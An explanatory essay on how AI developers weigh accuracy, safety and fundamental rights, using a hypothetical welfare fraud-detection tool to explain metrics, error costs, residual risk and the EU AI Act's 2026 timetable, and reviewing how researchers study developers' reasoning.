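# How AI developers decide about safety, performance and fundamental rights, and whether regulation can change how they decide

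## What developers decide, and what it means to regulate how they decide

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems decide what a system is for, which data it learns from, how to measure its success, how many errors to accept and when to release it. "Developer" here means anyone who shapes a system's design or release, including engineers, data scientists, product managers and the executives who approve a launch. Their choices largely determine how safe the system will be and whose rights it may harm, often long before a court or regulator sees it. Governments have begun to write rules for these choices, many of them in the European Union's AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024 and was amended in July 2026. People disagree about whether such rules change what developers decide or only what they write down about it.

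### One tool, from idea to daily use

In a hypothetical city, the welfare department receives more benefit claims than its investigators can check, so it asks a software company for a tool that scores each claim and flags those most likely to be fraudulent. Amsterdam built a real tool of this kind, called Smart Check.

The head of the welfare department and a product manager at the company define the problem. They know about the backlog, the budget and perhaps a newspaper story about fraud, but not how the tool will behave, since it does not exist yet. They may also not notice which alternatives they have ruled out. Many wrong claims are honest mistakes on a difficult form, for example, and better help with the form might save as much money. How they define the problem also helps determine whether the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses apply. The European Commission's *Essential Services*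 gives examples of which systems those requirements cover. They do not cover software that only suggests which official should assess a claim. They do cover software that flags claims for a fraud investigation, even though a human case handler takes over after the flag, because the flag can lead to scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal.

A data scientist then chooses the data, usually thousands of records of past investigations, each with an outcome. The records cover only the people whom investigators picked out, so she can't tell how many frauds the investigators missed. She also can't tell whether "fraud" in an old record meant a forged payslip or a letter that arrived late. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a guide for lawmakers, traces bias in automated decisions to unrepresentative data, social prejudice reflected in the data, and the objectives that developers set.

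The data scientist next chooses a metric, the measure of success. She may use the share of flagged claims that prove fraudulent or the share of all frauds that the tool finds, and she may compare error rates between groups. She can compare only groups that the data record, so if no column marks disability, she has no way to notice that the tool flags disabled claimants more often. Curl and Rozenshtein report that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible, so a commitment to fairness does not settle the choice of metric.

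A manager in the welfare department may well set the threshold, the score above which the tool flags a claim. He chooses it so that the tool flags as many claims as his investigators can handle in a week. That calculation leaves out the harm a false flag does to a claimant unless somebody adds it.

Testing the tool on old cases with known outcomes shows how it would have performed in the past, but little about how case handlers will react to a flag. A live pilot shows more. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of findings by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, tests of Smart Check revealed bias and the city revised the algorithm. In a pilot on real applications, some biases remained, including one against women.

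The release decision is the decision to launch, delay, restrict or withdraw a product. In the invented city, the head of the company and a senior official on the other side of the contract make it. Neither has read the code. They see a summary, a price and a date, and they depend on what their staff chose to put in the summary. Amsterdam decided against its tool after the pilot. The entry *Researchworthiness* in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register gives September 2023 as the end date.

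If the tool goes live, monitoring falls mostly to the case handlers. They meet the claimants the tool flagged but not the fraudulent ones it missed, so their experience can make it look better than it is. The company sees only what the city sends back. A claimant knows what the delay did to her household but not why the tool flagged her. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, cites this lack of explanation as a reason for having rules, since without one it is difficult to judge whether an applicant for a job or a benefit was unfairly disadvantaged.

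So nobody involved sees the whole process. The data scientist who knows that the fraud labels are poor does not set the threshold, and the manager who sets it may assume they are accurate. The resulting tool can be harmful even if no choice looked reckless to the person who made it.

### Performance, safety and fundamental rights

Performance is how well a system does its intended task, as measured by the chosen metrics. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm to people, whether the system breaks down or works as designed. The typical harm from a benefit tool is that a payment stops and a household cannot pay its rent. A powerful general-purpose model might cause harm by helping someone carry out a cyberattack. Fundamental rights are legally protected rights, such as privacy, non-discrimination and fair treatment, which limit what anyone may trade away for other gains. *Recital 58*, one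 of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the AI Act, includes social protection, non-discrimination, human dignity and an effective remedy, meaning a real chance to challenge the decision, among the rights at stake in benefit decisions.

These aims often support one another. If better data help the tool tell mistakes from fraud, the city catches more fraud and investigates fewer honest people, which improves performance and fair treatment. A tool that gives erratic scores whenever a field is blank performs badly and is unsafe. If a person checks the case before the city stops any payment, that protects the claimant's livelihood and her right to a fair decision.

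Safety, performance and fundamental rights can also conflict. Adding nationality to the data might raise the share of correct flags, but it would mean treating people differently because of where they come from. Safety rules can also reduce performance. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that strict content rules could make language models refuse sensitive but legitimate questions, which would make them poor teaching or research aids. They also describe the conflict between the public-safety benefits of AI surveillance and the privacy of the people it monitors.

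Rights also conflict with each other. To find out whether the fraud tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, the data scientist may need to know who belongs to it, and privacy law protects that kind of information most closely. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment to the EU's AI Act, lets providers and deployers use such data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and where synthetic or anonymised data would not suffice. They must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

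Lawyers handle such conflicts through proportionality. Roughly, a restriction of a right must serve a legitimate aim, be the mildest measure available, and impose a burden that does not outweigh the gain. Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, argue that the law often fails to turn such principles into precise instructions, which leaves developers and deployers to do the balancing. Companies, especially small ones, may be unprepared for this. Developers' reasoning matters to regulators in large part because the law leaves many questions to developers' judgement instead of setting a numerical threshold.

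### Mindset, knowledge, incentives and authority

A developer's mindset is the lasting habits of attention and beliefs about risk, uncertainty and responsibility that affect their choices. It influences, for example, whether they take a clean test result as proof that the tool is safe or ask which cases the test left out. Mindset is often the wrong explanation for a bad decision, however.

Suppose the invented city launches its tool even though the tool flags single mothers far too often. The data scientist may not have known that investigators used to target single mothers, so the records over-represent them. In that case she lacked knowledge that an hour with an experienced investigator would have given her. Or she may have known, but had an incentive to launch anyway, because her bonus depended on delivery in March and another round of tests would have taken until May. Or she may have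 known, cared and asked for the extra tests, but the product manager said no. She then had the right beliefs but lacked the authority to act on them. Mindset explains the launch only if she had the facts, the time and the power, and still assumed that fairness was someone else's job.

In practice the causes mix. People who lack the authority to get their requests approved can, after years of refusals, stop asking and eventually stop thinking about the issue. The distinction still matters because the remedy depends on the cause. An ethics course doesn't help a data scientist whose manager overruled her. People who see no reason to stop a launch won't do so even if they have the right to.

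### What a law can aim at

Regulation can target the finished product or its harms, the process by which developers decide, or the attitudes they bring to that process.

The case of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, shows how the product-and-harm approach works and how slow it is. Clearview built its database by copying billions of images from platforms such as Facebook. A lawsuit under Illinois's biometric privacy act and other states' privacy laws ended in a $50 million settlement, as Curl and Rozenshtein recount, but by then the database existed. This approach is attractive because it can be applied without examining how the company reasoned. However, somebody has to notice the harm and trace it to the system, which a benefit claimant can seldom do. Ferrigno and colleagues call liability for harmful behaviour indisputable in principle but problematic in practice, because AI is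 so complex and widespread.

A process duty is a legal duty about how a decision is made, for example to assess risks or to record reasons, rather than about its result. It applies before anyone suffers harm, and it can reach the people who know most about the system. But a careful process may still yield a bad product, as Amsterdam's fraud detection tool, Smart Check, partly shows. The register lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethical guide for the tool, and according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund the city spent a great deal of time and money on recommended practice. The tool was still neither fair nor effective in the pilot. However, the pilot exposed the failure and the city then gave the tool up, so the process worked for the release decision even though it failed to produce a good product. One city is weak evidence, and Amsterdam had no competitor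 about to launch its own fraud detector.

The line between regulating a product and regulating the process behind it is blurred. The July amendment added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. If a system has other purposes, its provider breaks the ban only if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has failed to put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. An investigator therefore has to look at what the developers foresaw and did, as well as what the system produces.

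Attitudes are the hardest target, because a regulator cannot observe a belief. It can observe documents, budgets, job titles and conduct, and it has to work through these:

- **Information.** The AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, may order companies under its direct supervision to give access to their AI systems and explain them.
- **Reasons.** A developer who uses sensitive data to look for bias must record why other data would not do.
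- **Roles.** The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can choose to sign, requires providers to name who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking the gravest risks.
- **Incentives.** Under the same code those people must receive staff, money, information and computing power, which makes it less costly for them to do the job properly.
- **Sanctions.** A company that refuses an inspection by the AI Office can face a penalty of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for every day of refusal.

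The code does mention attitudes directly. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must promote a "healthy risk culture" and ensure that the responsible people take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk. This comes close to a duty to promote a safety culture, the shared practices and expectations that determine whether people in an organisation notice, report and act on risks. But the report concentrates on the allocation of roles, which it finds most in need of clarification.

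The AI Act's literacy duty is meant to improve what staff know about AI, but the July amendment weakened it. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they must take measures to help staff develop it, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The stated reason for the change is the burden on smaller firms.

All these levers are limited because a well-argued risk assessment may come from a worried engineer or from a lawyer who fills in the form after the launch date is fixed. The second case is symbolic compliance, in which policies, roles or documents satisfy a rule without changing the underlying decisions. The developers' sincerity hardly matters to the claimant as long as they changed the threshold. It matters more when rule-makers did not foresee the problem and nobody outside is checking, which is common with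 new technology.

### The AI Act and its timetable in December 2026

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which puts an AI system on the market under its name, and the deployer, which uses it. In the invented case, the software company is the provider and the city is the deployer. A city that builds a tool under its own name for its own use is both.

The Act regulates systems according to risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. Among permitted uses, high-risk systems face the strictest requirements. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I of the Act), or because its use appears on a list that includes hiring, education, credit scoring and public benefits (Annex III). The Act imposes only transparency requirements on some other systems and no requirements on most.

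The Act covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, in a separate chapter. These models have no single use to classify, so the Act regulates them by their capabilities (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, research note last updated in October 2026). If the software company builds its fraud tool on another firm's language model, that firm is responsible for the model and the software company is responsible for the tool.

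High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them to December 2027. The stated reasons were late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Europe's standards bodies did miss deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The Commission was also late with its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. They were due on 2 February 2026, according to *AI Act*, a tracker by the law firm Arendt, but the Commission put drafts out for consultation only in May.

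The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except the last, which comes from the amending regulation.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency; enforcement begins for the rules already in application, including those on general-purpose models |
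| 2 December 2026 | Ban on non-consensual sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material; older generative systems must mark their output as artificial |
| 2 August 2027 | Each member state should have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for trying out AI systems |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring and benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |
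| 2 August 2030 | Last date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply |

In December 2026, the bans and the rules for general-purpose models are enforceable, but the high-risk requirements for a fraud tool are still a year away, and for some tools they are further off. A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, and under the European Union's amendment, one lawfully sold unit extends the exemption to later units of the same model. A benefits tool that a city puts into use in November 2027 and does not significantly redesign need not comply until August 2030. A hiring tool built for private employers and sold in the same month has no final deadline, which gives its provider a reason to launch early and then avoid major redesigns, including those that would make the tool fairer.

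## How choices about accuracy become choices about safety and rights

From December 2027, Article 15 of the AI Act will require a tool like the invented city's fraud detector to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy". In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) identify four decisions that someone has to make to assess this: which metrics to use, how to balance them, which data to measure them on, and what score is good enough for release. They use software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, as their example, but the same decisions arise for the fraud tool, and each helps determine who is harmed by its mistakes.

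Accuracy has a broader meaning in the AI Act than in data science, where it is the share of predictions that are correct. In its request for technical standards, the Commission used the word to mean a system's ability to do the task its designers intended. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, gives response time as an example. It counts towards accuracy in a connected car, where a slow output can injure someone, but it need not count where delay harms nobody.

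Article 15 requires providers to choose their own accuracy metrics and sets no minimum score. Providers must justify the metrics in the technical documentation and report the expected accuracy there, both overall and for particular groups of people. The instructions for deployers must also state the metrics and the levels reached, according to the European Commission's page *Article 15*. A European standard on accuracy is in preparation, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to describe procedures and leave the hard choices to providers. Standards bodies tend to avoid moral questions, and there is no scientific consensus on acceptable error rates that they could adopt.

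### Which errors count

Suppose the city's tool scores 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. A program that flags nobody is right about all 9,800 honest claims, so it is 98% accurate even though it catches no fraud. The same arithmetic applies to a skin cancer app that its makers advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that always reported "no melanoma" could be about as accurate.

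The data scientist is considering two thresholds. Setting A is lower and flags more claims than setting B.

| | Flag nobody | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 0 | 160 | 100 |
| Frauds missed | 200 | 40 | 100 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 0 | 980 | 196 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 89.8% | 97.04% |
| Precision (share of flags that are right) | none | 14% | 34% |
| Recall (share of frauds caught) | 0% | 80% | 50% |

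The useless program has the highest accuracy and setting A has the lowest. Accuracy gives every error equal weight, and because 98% of claimants are honest, it mostly measures how often the tool avoids flagging honest people. A developer who relies on it assumes that a missed fraud and a false alarm (a flag on an honest claimant) are equally bad.

Setting A has higher recall, but recall does not count false alarms. A developer who optimises for recall alone therefore ignores the harm to honest claimants, who make up six out of seven of the people setting A flags. Setting B has higher precision, but precision does not count missed frauds, which cost public money. Each metric is valid but measures something different, and the choice between them depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which cannot be determined from the data.

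### Combining metrics

A developer who distrusts any single metric can use one that combines several. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of frauds caught and the share of honest claimants left alone. It is 85% for setting A and 74% for setting B. The F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall that falls sharply if either is low, is 0.24 for setting A and 0.40 for setting B. Which setting looks better for the same 10,000 claims therefore depends on which of these two standard metrics the developer uses.

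The F score also comes in a version with an adjustable weight, β. With P for precision and R for recall, the formula is:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

A β above 1 gives recall more weight. Setting B still scores higher at β = 2 (0.46 to 0.41), but setting A scores higher at β = 3 (0.54 to 0.48). Few officials who sign off a release would realise that the choice of β determines whether the tool flags 784 more honest people. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues object to the F score on similar grounds. Because the effect of β is not linear, even a developer who knows how much more she cares about recall will struggle to pick the right value, and an auditor will find it harder still to infer her priorities from the score.

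A weighted sum is easier to read, at least with only a few metrics. Reporting every metric separately is even more transparent. The duty to report accuracy by group rests on similar reasoning, although the Act does not explicitly require providers to report their metrics separately. But setting a minimum score for each metric still involves balancing them. If the city requires a recall of at least 70%, only setting A passes, and if it requires a precision of at least 30%, only setting B does. The people who bear the error are those affected by the kind of error that was given less weight, and they are hard to identify from a combined score.

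### Putting a price on each error

The developer can also state the weights openly, as costs. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe the general idea, which is to multiply the penalty for one kind of error by a factor that expresses its relative importance. Let c_FP be the cost of a false alarm, c_FN the cost of a missed fraud, and p the probability that a claim is fraudulent. Flagging the claim costs (1 − p) × c_FP on average, because the flag does damage only if the claimant is honest. Leaving it alone costs p × c_FN on average. Flagging is cheaper when

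p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The rule assumes that correct decisions cause no loss and that the model's probabilities match how often fraud occurs, so that one in ten claims with a score of 10% is fraudulent.

Suppose a missed fraud costs the city €5,000 and a false alarm costs €100 of a case handler's time. The rule then gives a threshold of 100/5,100, or just under 2%. Since 2% of claims are fraudulent, the city would investigate even a claim with an average probability of fraud. Setting A costs €298,000 (40 missed frauds and 980 false alarms) and setting B costs €519,600, so the city should choose A.

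But the €100 covers only what the city pays. An honest claimant may lose a month's income, fall behind on rent or borrow at a high interest rate. If that harm comes to €2,000 per person, a false alarm costs €2,100 and the threshold rises to about 30%.

| Cost of one false alarm | Flag nobody | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 (city's cost only) | €1,000,000 | €298,000 | €519,600 |
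| €2,100 (with harm to the claimant) | €1,000,000 | €2,258,000 | €911,600 |

The preferred setting changes, although the model and its predictions are the same. About 7% of the claims that only setting A flags are fraudulent (60 of 844). The preference changes because this rate is well above a threshold of 2% but well below one of 30%. The first calculation omitted the €1.96 million of harm that claimants already bore under setting A.

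The figure of €2,000 for a missed rent payment and some sleepless weeks is a guess, but choosing between A and B doesn't require a good one, because B is cheaper whenever the harm exceeds about €283 per person. The decision whether to use the tool at all depends more on the estimate. If the harm exceeds roughly €2,450, which is not far above €2,000, flagging nobody is cheaper than either setting. A developer who refuses to put a number on the harm, perhaps because any number seems crude, is in effect treating it as zero.

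A deeper objection is that no valid number may exist. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that using such a factor in melanoma detection assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of the health system. Many people reject that assumption, and the same objection comes up in the dispute over rights, discussed below.

### Whose cases are in the test data

All these figures come from a test set, a collection of cases that the developer did not use to train the model. The developer must assume that these cases resemble the claims the tool will assess in use. This is doubtful for the fraud tool because the city's records leave out claims that nobody investigated. The number of missed frauds is therefore the least reliable figure in the table. The city could improve this estimate by investigating a random sample of claims, but that would mean investigating some people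 whom nobody suspects.

Developers usually build a test set by stratified sampling, which gives it the same proportions of, say, men and women as the full data. Matching the proportions of every combination of sex, age, ethnicity and outcome requires a very large dataset, so developers often match only each characteristic separately. The test set may then contain enough women and enough Black claimants but hardly any Black women.

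A small test set can hide serious problems. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 5% of honest people in some subgroup, and the test set contains 20 honest people from that subgroup. There is a 36% chance that the test will show no false alarms among them. Developers often estimate such uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing many alternative test sets from the same data and seeing how much the score varies. This helps them account for chance variation, but it doesn't make up for people missing from the data.

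Some choices about test data seem routine, such as whether to divide a dataset with several photographs of each patient by photograph or by patient. Dividing by patient gives a better idea of how the system will perform on new patients, but makes it harder to balance the characteristics of the photographs. A benefits office faces the same choice when its data includes people who have claimed more than once. Whichever option the developer chooses, nobody measures the errors that affect people with few examples in the data, and claimants may learn of those errors only when their payments stop.

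### When a score is good enough

Once she has the scores, the developer needs an acceptance threshold, the minimum performance at which the provider will release the system. This is separate from the threshold that triggers a flag. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show that even the seemingly natural test, comparison with people who do the same work, leaves much undecided. The developer must choose whether to compare the system with the average human or the best one, and whether it must beat humans on one metric or on all of them. She must also decide whether every subgroup has to pass, and whether the whole range of uncertainty has to lie above the acceptance threshold or only the central estimate.

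How well a system needs to perform also depends on its role. If a melanoma detector replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients, it should perform better than dermatologists. If it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, lower performance may be enough, because many patients would otherwise get no specialist examination.

Schnurr proposes a general rule that a high-risk AI system should be at least as accurate as the average human, or as any more accurate non-AI method in common use. It would be compared with other AI systems only once their level of accuracy had been established for a reasonable time, so that a single exceptional product would not make all its competitors unlawful. A provider that fell short could still release its system if it proved that the benefits outweighed the risks. The rule is friendly to providers, and Amazon and Microsoft were among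 the organisations that supported the project, but it is also one of the few proposals that a developer could apply.

The fraud tool is hard to compare with human investigators because nobody knows how accurate investigators are on claims they never opened. Software can also trouble more honest people at the same error rate because it opens more files. If half the files opened are mistakes, investigators who open 300 a year trouble 150 honest people, and software that opens 3,000 troubles 1,500. Schnurr considers requiring AI to beat humans by some margin, to make up for added risks such as opacity, but doubts that anyone could calculate the margin because the risks and benefits are too different in kind. He also suggests that systems report the uncertainty of each output, so that a case handler could treat a borderline flag with more suspicion.

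When managers set an acceptance threshold, they are deciding how much harm to tolerate. They rarely bear that harm themselves, and they seldom involve the claimants who do in the decision.

### The same total, different people

The city settles on setting B, which produces 196 false alarms. An analyst then looks at which honest claimants were flagged. One group, perhaps an ethnic minority, has 2,000 honest claimants, and the tool wrongly flagged 100 of them, or 5%. It wrongly flagged 96 of the 7,800 other honest claimants, or 1.2%. An honest member of the first group is about four times as likely to face an investigation as an honest claimant outside it.

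The earlier tables do not show this gap. If the tool had wrongly flagged 2% of each group (40 people in one and 156 in the other), its accuracy would still be 97.04% and its total cost still €911,600, because both figures combine the errors from the two groups. Reporting accuracy for particular groups, as the Act requires, could reveal the gap, but only if the provider examines the right groups and reports false alarms separately, since overall accuracy for each group might not be enough.

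Rights belong to individuals, so the city has to justify what it did to a wrongly flagged claimant, and it can't do that by pointing to what it saved on other people's claims. Catching fraud is clearly a legitimate aim, so the argument under the proportionality test will usually be about whether a milder measure would have worked and whether the burden on her is excessive.

A difference in error rates does not prove unlawful discrimination. Perhaps more people in the first group have irregular earnings, which are hard to report correctly, and the model flags their reporting errors as fraud. The city would then have an explanation, but it would still need to show that it couldn't have simplified the form or checked the flags before stopping payments. If the gap comes from old records of investigations that singled out the group, it is hard to see how the city could justify it.

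Cost and proportionality can therefore lead to different decisions. If the city lowered the first group's rate to 1.2%, it would spare about 75 honest people a false alarm but miss 40 more frauds. The missed frauds would cost €200,000 and the avoided false alarms would save €157,500, so the city would reject the change under the cost rule. A court might still require it, on the ground that a net cost of €42,500 is modest for ending unequal treatment. Equal rates are not a sufficient aim either, because the city could achieve them by wrongly flagging 294 more people in the second group, which would make the tool worse for them and no better for anybody else.

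### Whether harm to rights can be scored as risk

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. This engineering definition works tolerably well for injuries, but the Act also applies it to fundamental rights, and some legal scholars think that measuring the value of a right is a contradiction. They see rights as moral boundaries on what companies and governments may do, so a low risk score cannot justify crossing them. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it said that it could not quantify the effects on fundamental rights, at least not in money.

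In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) argue that the two ideas are compatible. They note that courts already put figures on rights. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court awarded €400 to a man whose personal data the Commission had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. Judges also have to assess how serious an interference with a right is before deciding whether it is proportionate.

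The second point seems stronger than the first. Damages compensate someone for a wrong that has already happened, and paying them would not have given the Commission permission to transfer the data. But proportionality does depend on comparing degrees, so people who refuse all measurement need to explain how judges make that comparison.

Gasiola and colleagues read the Act as balancing in two steps. The first weighs the possible harm to rights, health and safety against the system's purpose, which gives the risk the system would pose without regulation. The second weighs how much a rule would reduce that risk against the burden it would place on providers, deployers and regulators. A ban avoids the risk, the requirements for high-risk systems reduce it, and leaving a system unregulated accepts it.

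The rules on emotion recognition illustrate the first step. The Act bans emotion recognition at work, except for medical and safety reasons. The intrusion on the employee is much the same in both cases, so the purpose must make the difference. For the fraud tool, the EU's legislators have largely done the balancing already by putting public benefits on the list of high-risk uses. The provider has to redo part of that balancing when it manages the remaining risk or claims an exemption on the grounds that its particular system poses no significant risk.

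Leaving that work to the provider is dangerous, because each part of the definition can be read in several ways. Probability, for example, depends on which event the provider counts. Under setting B, an honest claimant has a 2% chance of a false alarm each time the tool scores her claim. If the tool scored her every month and its errors were independent, her chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be about 22%. The chance that the tool will wrongly flag at least one person among the 10,000 is practically 100%. All three figures are correct, and a provider that wants a low risk rating will prefer the 2% figure.

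Providers have even more discretion when they measure rare harms. If the test set contains 20 honest people from a subgroup and the tool flags none of them, one analyst may report a false alarm rate of zero, while a more cautious one would report that the true rate could be as high as 14%. The first approach allows a provider to lower its measured risk by collecting less data. Gasiola and colleagues call such manoeuvres "risk hacking" and recommend that providers estimate probability under several interpretations.

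Severity is harder to measure, since a loss of privacy may leave no visible trace and the same loss matters more to some people than to others. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms instead of pricing them, for example on a scale from low to very high, and learning the order from what courts and legislators have decided. Ranking avoids the absurdity of putting a euro value on free speech, but it doesn't settle the choice between settings A and B. Everyone may agree that losing a month's benefits is worse than an intrusive interview and still not know how many interviews are as bad as one lost month. Attaching numbers to the scale brings back the exchange rate between harms that the critics object to.

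The two parts then have to be combined. The textbook method is expected risk, in which one multiplies the probability of each harmful event by its severity and adds up the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Under this formula, a harm with a severity of 1,000,000 and a probability of one in a million counts for less than a harm with a severity of 20 and a probability of one in ten. Gasiola and colleagues doubt that the Act works this way, since some of its bans take little account of likelihood. For instance, it prohibits the police, with certain exceptions, from using live facial recognition in public places, however rarely it might go wrong. Gasiola and colleagues argue for a "severity-first" reading, which identifies the gravest harms before considering their probability. An assessor who begins with probability may discard a rare harm before considering its severity. A severity-first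 assessment of the fraud tool would consider the family that loses its home before the average claimant's inconvenience.

This reading fits the Act's bans and its list of high-risk uses better than expected risk does, but it does not fully answer the critics. Gasiola and colleagues hold that harm to the core of a right always outweighs a system's purpose, yet they allow that a very low probability of harm could move such a system from the banned category to the high-risk one. People who regard rights as boundaries will see this as the kind of trade they reject. Scores seem useful for comparing designs and finding harms a developer would otherwise overlook, but they are a much weaker basis for permitting those harms.

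### How much residual risk is acceptable

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the provider has taken its precautions. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until the residual risk is "judged to be acceptable". Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes this as the language of product safety rather than of a bill of rights. A manufacturer of circular saws can reasonably accept that a few users will hurt themselves, but it is stranger for a company to accept that some discrimination will remain.

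Earlier drafts differed on how far a provider must go to reduce risks. The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce them "as far as possible". In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, written during the EU negotiations, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) considered that unworkable, because there is always one more precaution to take. They cited medical devices, where the Commission objected in 2010 to a standard that let manufacturers weigh the cost of reducing risks. The revised standard left no room for economic considerations, and the bodies that certify devices reported that they no longer knew where a manufacturer could stop. Some consultants advised their clients to put the economic analysis in a separate document. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that if a rule forbids weighing costs, companies may still do so and just keep the analysis out of the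 file that inspectors read.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a standard of reasonableness. In negligence cases, common-law courts consider how likely and how severe the harm is, how burdensome precautions would be, and how far they would reduce the usefulness of the activity. For example, a speed limit of five kilometres an hour would save lives, but hardly anyone wants it. To keep companies from using this reasoning as an excuse, the weighing should favour caution. British safety law does this by requiring risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so a firm may omit a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

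The final Act requires providers to remove or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", wording that the European Parliament had proposed. Parliament also wanted the remaining risk to be "reasonably judged" acceptable, but the final text omits "reasonably". Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, nevertheless interprets the text as including the British principle, though a regulator could interpret it more strictly.

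These standards can lead to different decisions even on small matters. Suppose a second case handler could review each of setting B's 296 flags before any payment stops, at €40 per flag, and would catch half of the false alarms without letting any fraud through. The reviews would cost €11,840. If we count only the €100 that each false alarm costs the city, they would save €9,800, which is too little to pass an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. The British principle would still require them, because a cost about a fifth larger than the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. If we also count the harm to claimants, the benefit rises to €205,800, and any of the standards would require the reviews.

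Teichmann notes that the Act sets no numerical limit on how much bias or loss of privacy may remain. He argues that systematic discrimination would probably be unacceptable whatever the calculation showed, because it conflicts with a right. He also expects the standard to become stricter over time. If nobody knows how to remove a certain bias in 2027, a provider may be able to defend leaving it in, but not once a reliable method exists.

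Most providers of high-risk systems may assess their own compliance before release, although regulators can challenge their judgement later. The company that sells the fraud tool will therefore usually be the first to decide whether €11,840 is too much to pay. It knows its own costs far better than it knows how a stopped payment affects a household.

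## How researchers study developers' reasoning

Suppose the company that sells the fraud tool refuses to pay €11,840 for a second check of the flags, and a researcher wants to know why. She can ask the product manager, but he may have forgotten, be bound by a confidentiality agreement, or give a better-sounding reason than his real one. She can sit in on the company's meetings if it lets her, or read its code and emails if they ever become public. She can also present the same choice to several hundred other product managers under varied circumstances, which would show what tends to influence them but not why this one refused.

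Most researchers study developers' reasoning by asking developers about it. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of responsible AI work (work inside companies on fairness, safety, privacy, transparency and related aims) in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. They started from 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with about 27 participants on average; 28 used surveys, with an average of 201 participants; and 26 used workshops, usually with about a dozen people. Some studies combined methods, and only two ran controlled experiments. The interview average is approximate at best, because the review also gives a range of 12 to 55 participants and a standard deviation of 25.79, which is too large for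 that range.

The review covers work published up to August 2025, most of it on older predictive systems like the fraud tool. Deng and colleagues doubt that the findings carry over to generative AI, and they call for studies of frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. By their count, 130 of the papers included participants from the United States, 62 from the United Kingdom or the rest of Europe, and nine from Asia. A later passage gives the United States a much smaller share, but Western countries are overrepresented in both accounts. Brown, Larasati and colleagues (2024) found a similar imbalance in *A Qualitative Study on Cultural Hegemony and the Impacts of AI*. They identified 27 qualitative studies of how AI practitioners see the technology's impact, then searched specifically for work on under-represented countries and found four more.

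This research mostly studies engineers, user-experience researchers and responsible AI specialists. It includes few product managers, lawyers or executives, so there is least evidence about the people who approve a launch.

### Interviews, surveys and workshops

Interviews are the best way to learn things the researcher did not know to ask about. For example, a product manager might mention that a client's lawyer wrote the risk assessment, which a questionnaire probably would not have asked about.

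An interview records only what a developer tells a stranger afterwards. People who volunteer for an interview about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do, and few will tell a fairness researcher that they have little interest in fairness. To protect participants, researchers often leave out the company and the product, so readers can't compare what a developer said with what the system did. Of the 27 studies that Brown and colleagues found, 12 did not discuss the participants' demographics either.

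When researchers interview the same people more than once, any change in the answers can't be due to a change in who was interviewed. Deng and colleagues describe a study in which Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. Any change in their answers could still reflect a change in what the industry considered a respectable answer, rather than in how they reasoned.

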